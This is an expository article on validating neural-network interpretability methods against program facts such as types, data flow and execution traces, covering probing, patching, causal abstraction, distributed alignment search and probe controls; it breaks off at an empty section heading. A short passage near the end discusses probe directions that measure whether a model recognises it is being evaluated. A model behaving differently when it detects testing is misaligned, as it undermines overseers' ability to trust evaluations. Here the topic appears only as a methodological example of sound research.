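# Programs as ground-truth testbeds for validating interpretability methods

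## Programs, the facts that can be checked about them, and the methods under test

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of numbers, with no record of what each one does. A researcher may conclude that one part of a language model tracks the tense of a sentence, or that a few components together copy a name from earlier in the text. For most networks, there is no known correct answer to check such a conclusion against. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that this missing mapping from weights to functional roles hinders the evaluation of interpretability methods.

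Knowing what task a network performs is not enough to establish which algorithm it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes research on networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock face. Anyone can work out the correct output for every input. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the algorithm the networks had learned in terms of representation theory. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that includes both. The first two teams had worked carefully, but they had no answer key against which to check their explanations.

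The usual substitutes for an answer key have weaknesses. One is to compare a method's result with an explanation people worked out earlier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that an automated system can score well by memorising the published analysis. Another is to judge whether an explanation sounds right, but *Pando* (2026) points out that this can reward plausible explanations that do not help anyone predict what the model will do.

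Programs provide ground truth for testing interpretability methods in two ways. A parser, type checker or interpreter can compute facts about a piece of code, and researchers can then look for those facts inside a network that reads the code. Researchers can also build a network to run a known program, as *Tracr* (2023) does with a compiler. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks of this second kind the clearest established source of ground truth for locating a mechanism inside a network.

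A program fact is a property of a program that can be established with a parser, type checker, static analyser or execution trace, without using a neural network. An internal variable is a quantity that a network holds and uses to produce its output. A type checker can establish that a variable holds an integer even if a network that completes the same code never computes this, so a program fact is at first only a candidate for an internal variable.

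### What tools can establish about a program

The Python function below takes a list of integers and a limit, and returns the sum of the elements smaller than the limit. It also counts the elements but never uses the count.

```
1  def total(xs: list[int], cap: int):
2      s = 0
3      n = 0
4      for x in xs:
5          n = n + 1
6          if x < cap:
7              s = s + x
8      return s
```

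We can establish facts about this function through static analysis or execution tracing. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (Su and McMillan, 2025) defines static analysis as examining code without executing it. Execution tracing runs the code on a particular input and records what happens. Because static analysis covers every possible run, it often yields a list of possibilities, whereas a trace gives one definite answer that is valid only for its input.

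Static analysis starts with a parser, which turns the text into a syntax tree. The tree is nested, so line 7, for instance, sits inside the `if` on line 6, which sits inside the loop on line 4. Most other facts come from further passes over this tree.

A type is the kind of value that a variable or expression can hold. The header of `total` declares two types, `list[int]` for `xs` and `int` for `cap`, which a parser can read directly. The other three variables have no declared types, so a type checker has to infer them. It infers that `x` is an integer because it is an element of a list of integers, and that `s` and `n` are integers because each starts at 0 and only has integers added to it. This difference matters when testing networks because only declared types are in the text for a network to copy. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) built their data around this difference by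 generating the same programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, with 90,000 examples of each.

Scope is the region of a program in which a name refers to a particular variable. The Python documentation's *Execution model* ties scope to blocks, which include modules, function bodies and class definitions but not loops. All five variables of `total` therefore belong to the whole function, and `x` still exists on line 8, after the loop has ended. In Java, the same loop variable would go out of scope when the loop ended. A compiler determines scope by recording which names the code assigns in each block.

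Control flow is the order in which statements can execute. An analyser represents it as a graph with an arrow from one statement to another if the second can run immediately after the first. In `total`, line 4 has an arrow to line 5 for when there is another element and an arrow to line 8 for when the list has run out. Line 6 has arrows to line 7 and back to line 4.

Data flow concerns which assignment supplies the value each time a variable is used. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (Bieber, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that computes this from the control-flow graph by passing information along the arrows until nothing changes. For the `s` on line 8, the first sweep starts with only the assignment on line 2 reaching the top of the loop. The sweep then passes through line 7, which assigns `s` again, and returns to the top with both assignments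 as candidates. Another sweep adds nothing, so the analysis stops, having found that the value line 8 returns may come from either line. It comes from line 2 if the list holds no element below the limit, and otherwise from line 7.

The backward slice of a value is the set of statements that can affect it through data flow, control flow or both. The slice of the returned `s` contains lines 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. It excludes lines 3 and 5 because `n` does not affect the result. The limit `cap` is in the slice because it is used in the comparison that decides whether line 7 runs, although no assignment copies it into `s`.

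Researchers get runtime values by running the program. For `xs = [3, 9, 4]` and `cap = 5`, the loop makes three passes. It adds 3 and 4 to `s` because they are below the limit and skips 9, so the function returns 7. Python's standard library function `sys.settrace` can call a function the researcher supplies as each line runs, and that function can record the value of every variable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used `sys.settrace` to label real Python code with the final value of a variable.

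| Name | Type | Scope | Assigned on line | Assignment that can reach each use | Values in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `xs` | `list[int]`, declared | `total` | 1 | line 4 uses line 1 | [3, 9, 4] |
| `cap` | `int`, declared | `total` | 1 | line 6 uses line 1 | 5 |
| `x` | `int`, inferred | `total` | 4 | lines 6 and 7 use line 4 | 3, 9, 4 |
| `n` | `int`, inferred | `total` | 3, 5 | line 5 uses line 3 or 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
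| `s` | `int`, inferred | `total` | 2, 7 | lines 7 and 8 use line 2 or 7 | 0, 3, 3, 7 |

In the last column, the entries for `n` and `s` give the value before the loop, then the value after each pass. The trace also shows something static analysis did not determine, which is that the value on line 8 in this run comes from line 7 on the third pass. For a model, too, knowing the path through a program is different from knowing the values along it. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark built on whole code repositories, reports that models may find the right region of execution and still infer the wrong values.

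### Why labels for programs are cheap and firm

Every entry in that table came from a mechanical procedure that runs as easily on a million functions as on one. Bieber and colleagues ran their library on about 3.3 million Python submissions to programming contests and obtained a graph for 96 per cent of them. Nearly all the failures were files that Python's own parser also rejects. Gorgone and Carcassi needed no analyser for their type labels, because the script that generated each program also chose the types.

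Labels for natural language are harder to get than labels for code. Someone has to read the sentence to judge which noun a pronoun refers to or whether a remark is sarcastic, and a second reader may disagree. With code, two people who run the same tool on the same function get the same answer.

A researcher can also change what a program computes, or change only its text, and know the new label exactly each time. Lowering `cap` from 5 to 4, a single-character edit, makes the function return 3, because 4 is no longer below the limit. Renaming `s` to `q` throughout leaves the trace the same. It is difficult to be as sure that an edit to an English sentence has changed only one thing about its meaning.

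The labels are not perfect. Bieber and colleagues call their analysis "best-effort", since Python code can generate and run code that no static tool detects, and Python does not enforce type annotations at runtime.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in these tests are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. Facts about a program concern its variables and statements, so researchers have to match each fact to a token position, which causes practical problems. Bieber and colleagues note that one token can span two neighbouring elements of the syntax tree. Gorgone and Carcassi found that their setup for one model, CodeLlama, had split a special marker into four tokens, and their measured accuracy rose when they fixed this.

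An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while it processes an input. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token alone. The network then updates it in a series of layers. CodeLlama's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 of them, and its residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the stream and adds its output back. If h is the stream before a layer, and one leaves out a normalisation step, the layer computes

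h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Every step is an addition, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of the outputs of all components so far. This makes it possible to ask how much a single component contributed.

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, each head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez and colleagues say that attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored knowledge. In `total`, attention would bring the value of `cap` to the place where the code compares it with `x`.

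In models that generate text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at `cap` on line 1 therefore cannot reflect the comparison on line 6. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

### The methods and what each one claims

Suppose a model reads the definition of `total`, followed by `total([3, 9, 4], 5) ==`, and gives the highest logit to 7. The methods below provide different kinds of explanations for how the model produced this output.

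Researchers use probing to test what information the activations contain. They run the model on many programs, store the activations at a chosen layer and position, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a label from them, such as the type of `x` or the value of `s` after the second pass. They then measure the probe's accuracy on programs that were not in its training data. High accuracy supports the claim that the fact is recoverable, meaning that an external classifier can read it from the activations. It does not show that the model uses the fact, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe can also succeed through a surface cue, such as a variable's name, that predicts the label even when the model has not computed it, so careful studies control for such cues.

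Input attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to the output. Some versions use gradients, which measure how much the logit for 7 would change if a token's representation changed slightly. Others remove or mask tokens and observe the effect. The scores don't show what the network did with the token in between. A token's importance also depends on what it is compared with. In the example call, replacing the 9 with an 8 leaves the answer at 7, while replacing it with a 2 changes the answer to 9. Barez and colleagues add that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

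Patching is an experiment on the network. The researcher needs two inputs that differ in one respect, say the call with a limit of 5, where the answer is 7, and the same call with a limit of 4, where the answer is 3. The model processes the first input, but at one component the researcher overwrites the activation with its value from the second. With M as a measure of the output, such as the logit for 7 minus the logit for 3,

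effect = M(ordinary run) − M(run with the replaced activation).

A large effect supports the claim that what the component holds causally affects the answer on these inputs. Ablation is a cruder version of this intervention that replaces the component's value with zero, an average, or a value resampled from other inputs, rather than with a chosen alternative. A small effect is less conclusive than a large one, because other components may hold the same information and make up for the loss.

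Circuit discovery extends these interventions to the whole network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, here perhaps the comparison with the limit. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose replacement barely changes the result. It has to run the model once for every connection it tests. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient, which scores all connections using only two forward passes and one backward pass.

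Researchers then judge the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when they replace everything outside it. The score depends on the kind of replacement, or ablation, they use. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, because it may reproduce the output on the test examples but omit a route that the model takes on others.

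A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model trained, without labels, to rewrite each of a network's activation vectors as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to `n` on line 5 and to similar variables in other programs might be named "loop counter". The claim is that the dictionary contains meaningful units of the network's own representation. Good reconstruction does not establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a feature can have a coherent description and still play no part in the network's later computation.

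Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the output. A common method takes the average activation over examples of one kind, subtracts the average over examples of another, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. For example, one could subtract the average for programs with integer variables from the average for programs with string variables, and use the difference to try to make a model write `str` where it would have written `int`. If the output shifts as intended, and a random direction of the same size does much less, the chosen direction has a specific effect on the behaviour. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who ran a similar comparison, caution that such a result does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

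## When a fact about a program is also a fact about the model

A type checker can settle whether `x` in `total` is an integer, but not whether a particular model works this out and uses it.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) study language models that judge code. They record separately whether each program passes its tests and whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on it is right. When a model rejects a faulty program, the verdict is right although the program is wrong. They also cite earlier work in which probes trained to detect correct programs could track the model's own judgement instead.

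The gap is harder to see when two procedures give the same answers by different steps. For `total([3, 9, 4], 5)`, the function as written keeps a running sum, which is 0 before the loop and then 3, 3 and 7. Another procedure sums the whole list to get 16, sums the elements at or above the limit to get 9, and subtracts to get 7. It agrees with `total` on every list and limit. A transformer could plausibly work this way, because an attention head can combine information from all the elements at once.

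Suppose a network has learned to subtract, and a researcher searches it for the running sum after the second pass, which is 3 in the trace. A single run proves little because 3 is also the first element of the list, so the researcher tests many lists. The network has no variable that tracks the running sum across these lists. A method that reports no running sum is therefore correct, but a benchmark that scores methods against the trace will mark it wrong.

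### The argument from a label to a verdict on a method

Anyone who uses a program fact as the answer key for a network has to assume four things:

1. The fact is true of the program.
2. The model's output depends on the fact.
3. The model computes the fact as a separate variable.
4. A good method would find that variable.

If all four hold, a method that does not report the fact has failed. A parser or an interpreter can establish only that the fact is true of the program. In the subtracting network, the trace is correct and the output varies with the running sum, but the network has no separate variable for a method to find.

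### Errors in the labels

Even the label may be false. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, applies to properties of what programs compute, such as whether a function ever returns a negative number. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover facts about the text itself, such as whether line 7 sits inside an `if`. Data flow analysis has a similar limit, because deciding whether an assignment can ever supply a value means deciding whether some path through the program ever runs.

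Static analysers therefore make mistakes, and their designers choose which kind. A "may" analysis reports everything that could happen on some path through the control-flow graph, such as that the `s` on line 8 may come from line 2 or line 7. If someone added `if x < x: s = 100` to the loop, an analyser that does not evaluate conditions would list the new assignment as another source, although it can never run. A model that correctly ignored this assignment would then appear to have missed a dependence.

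A must analysis reports only what holds on every path. It will not report that the returned value comes from line 7, even in a program that always calls `total` with a small element in the list. If a model has inferred this connection, must labels make the inference look unfounded.

A trace covers only the path the program took, so the example run never shows the value from line 2 reaching the return. Tests also cover only the paths they run. Campos and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes all its tests, so they mislabel any program whose bugs no test triggers.

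An extractor can also miss a fact, which does most harm when a dataset treats everything the extractor did not report as a negative example. For example, a rule might recognise accumulators written as `s = s + x` but not as `s += x`. If the rule finds 80 of 100 accumulators, a probe that identifies exactly those 100 will have a measured precision of 80 per cent, because 20 of its correct answers count as false positives. Extractors that label variables by role are especially likely to miss cases, because programmers can write the same role in many ways. Labelling code the rule does not cover as "unknown" would keep these cases out of the negatives.

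### What the output depends on

The trace records the count `n`, but a model can complete `total([3, 9, 4], 5) ==` without counting anything. Restricting the labels to the backward slice of the returned value removes `n`, but doesn't show that the model's output depends on the remaining values, because the model may have seen the same call in training and recalled the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on a fact about the program by changing that fact, without examining the model's internals. Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 should change the answer from 7 to 3. If the model still answers 7, its output does not depend on the limit in this case, and there is no reason to expect the model to compute a comparison with the limit.

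The program's values and the model's values also differ when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a model treats 9 as below the limit and answers 16. It may have held the running sums 0, 3, 12 and 16. If so, a method that reports 12 after the second pass has described the model correctly, even though the program's trace gives 3.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. An internal variable that represents a property of the program can therefore be wrong about it, even though a fact about the program is true by definition.

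### Swapping the variable between two inputs

The theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter standard than whether a fact can be read from the activations. It defines when a simple causal model, such as an algorithm, correctly summarises a more complicated one, such as a network. Changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network must have the same effect on the output.

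In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test whether a network implements an algorithm by using interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact result. They imagine a network that adds three numbers, and hypothesise that it adds the first two and then the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. In the source input (4, 5, 6), the first two numbers add up to 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses this 9 in place of 1 + 2, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. So if some location in the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, running the network on the base input and overwriting the activation there with the one from the source input should make the network output 12.

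They also construct a network in which a probe succeeds and the swap fails. For inputs i, j and k, its three hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output layer gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, which holds 3 for the input (1, 2, 3). Replacing that 3 with the 9 from (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6 because nothing later in the network uses the neuron, so i + j is not an internal variable even though a probe can recover it.

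The same test distinguishes the two ways of computing `total`. The base is `[3, 9, 4]` and the source is `[2, 4, 8]`, both with a limit of 5. The output for the source is 6.

| Variable taken from the source | Value in the base | Value from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum after the second pass | 3 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Sum of the whole list | 16 | 14 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Sum of the elements not below the limit | 9 | 8 | 16 − 8 = 8 |

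A network that keeps a running sum should output 10 after the swap. In the subtracting network, swapping one of its two sums gives 5 or 8, and swapping both gives 6. Ordinary testing can't tell the two procedures apart because they give the same output for every input.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Let A be the algorithm, V one of its variables, N the network, L the location that supposedly holds V, and D a set of pairs of a base b and a source s. Then

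IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ over (b, s) in D of 1[ N(b; L ← L(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ].

Here N(b; L ← L(s)) is the network's output on b when L has its activation from s, and A(b; V ← V(s)) is the algorithm's output on b when V has its value from s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The choice of pairs matters because if V has the same value in both inputs, the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output, and a location that has no effect on the network's output will pass. In their experiments on a language model, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates from swaps that involved a change in the output label.

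### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, in which case swapping single neurons will miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a two-neuron network for logical AND. Its inputs p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

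h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

For the base (0, 1), the correct answer is "false". Under an algorithm that stores p separately, taking p from the source (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Swapping h₁ alone gives a total of about 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. But if we first rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are p and q. Swapping the p coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a total of 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

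Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. The researcher freezes the network and chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable. If the columns of the matrix R are k perpendicular directions of unit length, and h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the swap is

h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b).

Each swap replaces the part of the base activation that lies along k directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent then adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions. In the original method, the researcher has to try different values of k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns k.

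Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an IIA of 100 per cent, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached 60 per cent. The researchers also tested an algorithm that solves the same task but stores only the identity of the first object. Its IIA was close to 50 per cent, which is chance, so DAS did not give a high IIA to every algorithm that produces the right answers.

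Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace that passed every swap for the variable "the first word entails the second". A further rotation split this subspace into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. At that layer, the model had stored the two words but had no separate variable for whether the first entails the second. Similarly, in a model that reads `total`, a subspace that seems to hold the result of `x < cap` might hold only the values of `x` and `cap`, which the model has not yet compared.

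### Several explanations of one network

The last assumption, that a good method would find the variable, depends on there being one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

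A search of the network found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the activations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where their variables could be located. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

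As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few cases that can expose a wrong explanation. `total` has unlimited inputs, so it should rule out more wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale must show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

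A benchmark can be too narrow if it accepts only one reference circuit. If a network contains 85 perfect circuits, a method that returns any of the other 84 is penalized for a valid answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even if a network and an algorithm match under all corresponding interventions, the match does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

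Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it is less useful for testing a method, because the tester has to decide which answers to mark as correct.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond by asking the narrower question of whether two networks share an algorithm. They devised six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two use counting. They built a transformer for each procedure and generated 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96 per cent accurate. They then scored how similar the networks' activations were. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between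 the sorting and counting groups. Activations can therefore reveal a difference between procedures that the outputs don't show, at least when researchers have many implementations to compare.

### When the alignment does the computing

DAS considers only rotations, but networks can also encode information in non-linear ways, so researchers might want to allow any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this would make the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

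- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange test under some invertible map, roughly because no layer loses information about the input. The map can recover the exact input from the activations, compute the values the algorithm would hold at that point, and select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. A test using such a map would detect a running sum in the subtracting network, but only because the map computed the sum.

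The team also trained non-linear maps on real language models. The models had to read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and supply the recipient's name. The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. By contrast, the IIA of linear maps on a model with 410 million parameters roughly followed the model's own progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

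The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map no longer worked. They call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting.

Requiring the maps to be linear helps, but researchers disagree about how much. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, creating an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

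In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since described a broader version of the problem. Suppose one direction in the activations separates inputs by some fact, and an unrelated direction influences the output. A linear map can link the two so that swapping the fact appears to control the output. They prove that this can happen with invertible linear maps and, under stricter conditions, with rotations.

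Their main example is the carried digit in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry information with the second's should change 91 to 81. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions could. Yet deleting those two dimensions only reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models can compensate for deleted components, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use these dimensions to add. The researchers could also make the same carry information shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

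Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that passes the interchange test, in a minimal sense, because the swaps give real control over its output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the alignment, which a contrived map is unlikely to do.

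Programs make that requirement easy to test. A researcher can learn an alignment for the running sum on lists of three elements, then try it on lists of six with different limits and variable names. Running the program with `s` overwritten partway through gives the correct prediction for every new swap. If the alignment fails on the longer lists, it probably overfit the training examples and did not identify a variable the network uses in general.

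## How a method can report a variable that is not there

A method produces a false positive when it reports an internal variable or connection that the network does not have or does not use. The unrestricted maps of the last section do this when they compute a running sum themselves, so that the sum appears to be in the network. Probes, patches, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can produce false positives in related ways. Researchers catch these errors with controls, usually by running the same method where there is nothing to find.

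### Probes that learn the labels themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task even if the network never did. Suppose the activation at each position in an English text encodes only the word at that position. A large enough probe could memorise each word's usual part of speech and then tag new sentences accurately, even though the network had computed nothing about grammar.

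Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to label English words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Then

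selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the control labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly disables neurons during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

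Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which obtains labels by prompting the language model, disputes the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone. If it did, the probe should do equally well on any representation. The ELMo results support this objection, because the same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on control labels using the first layer and 65.2 per cent using the second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. The paper's own probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make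 it the least selective of those compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite.

An alternative is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising a long list of words then takes many bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not require tuning the probe's size.

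### Random labels per name and per occurrence

In code, variable names are the closest counterpart to words. For the control, a researcher can give each name one random label and use it at every occurrence, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, or draw a new label for each occurrence. This choice determines which errors the control can catch.

If the control assigns one random label to each name, a probe can score well by recognising names and memorising their labels. A high control score therefore means the probe may have done the same with the real labels. If the control assigns a new random label to each occurrence, nothing in the code predicts the label, so every probe should score at chance on held-out examples. A higher score suggests a fault in the experiment, such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test data.

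An invented example shows what can slip through. Of 1,000 variables, 500 are integers, and some variables have names like `i`, `n` or `count`:

| | Name like `i`, `n` or `count` | Other name |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 400 | 100 |
| Not an integer | 50 | 450 |

A rule that uses only the name, and labels a variable "integer" if its name is in the left-hand column, correctly classifies 400 integers and 450 other variables. It scores 85 per cent without using any assignment or operation in the code. If we draw a new random label for each occurrence, a classifier with the same information scores about 50 per cent. The difference of 35 points is the rule's selectivity, which is high enough to pass.

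A control that gives each name one random label may expose a classifier that relies on names. If the classifier can tell `i` from `n`, and every name in the test data also occurs in training, it can approach 100 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of about −15 points. But a classifier that detects only whether a name looks like a counter cannot memorise separate labels for `i` and `n`. With many names of each kind, it scores near chance on this control too, so its selectivity can still be high. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong when the control does not test for such a cue.

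To test whether the probe relies on variable names, the researcher replaces every name with a neutral one, such as `v1` or `v2`, and runs the model again. The rule that predicts type from names now always predicts "not an integer", and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If the probe's accuracy stays at 85 per cent, it must be using something other than names. A fall is harder to interpret. The model itself may guess types from names, in which case the probe correctly detected the model's guess. Unfamiliar names could also make the model worse at inferences it makes in ordinary code.

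### Position, wording and other surface cues

Position is another cue, because variables near the top of a program may have different types from those further down, and a running sum tends to grow with each pass of a loop. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, trained probes to predict whether a patch with a given hidden state would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could predict success well from position alone.

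The researchers used two controls to test whether the probes were using only position. One gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were using more than position.

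For a quantity that changes over time, a researcher can train a control probe on whole sequences of labels swapped between inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with networks that track a running state, such as the depth of nested brackets. On the bracket task, the control probes scored about 24 per cent, as expected from position alone, while the real probes scored 100 per cent. For `total`, this would mean labelling one call with the running sums from another call of the same length. Probes for runtime values also need to be compared with a baseline that guesses among the values already in the text.

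A more general control is a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, with no access to the network. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. Several earlier tests had compared texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, and such a classifier could tell the two sets apart by topic and style.

Correcting for surface differences can introduce new errors. In Braun's simulations without contamination, one simple correction gave false alarms in 3 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the control set. Braun's final method produced one significant result on real models. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect, was 0.0075. When Braun included the uncertainty of the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

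The wording of a researcher's prompts can also create the effect. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions that are supposed to measure whether a model recognises a test. Researchers build these, like steering directions, by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with ordinary ones. Noël changed only the framing around the task text. Across four models from one family, the correlation between the direction's score and model size was +0.94 with one framing and −0.82 with another. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Example programs written from a single template are therefore not enough to support a comparison between models.

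### Dead salmon and untrained networks

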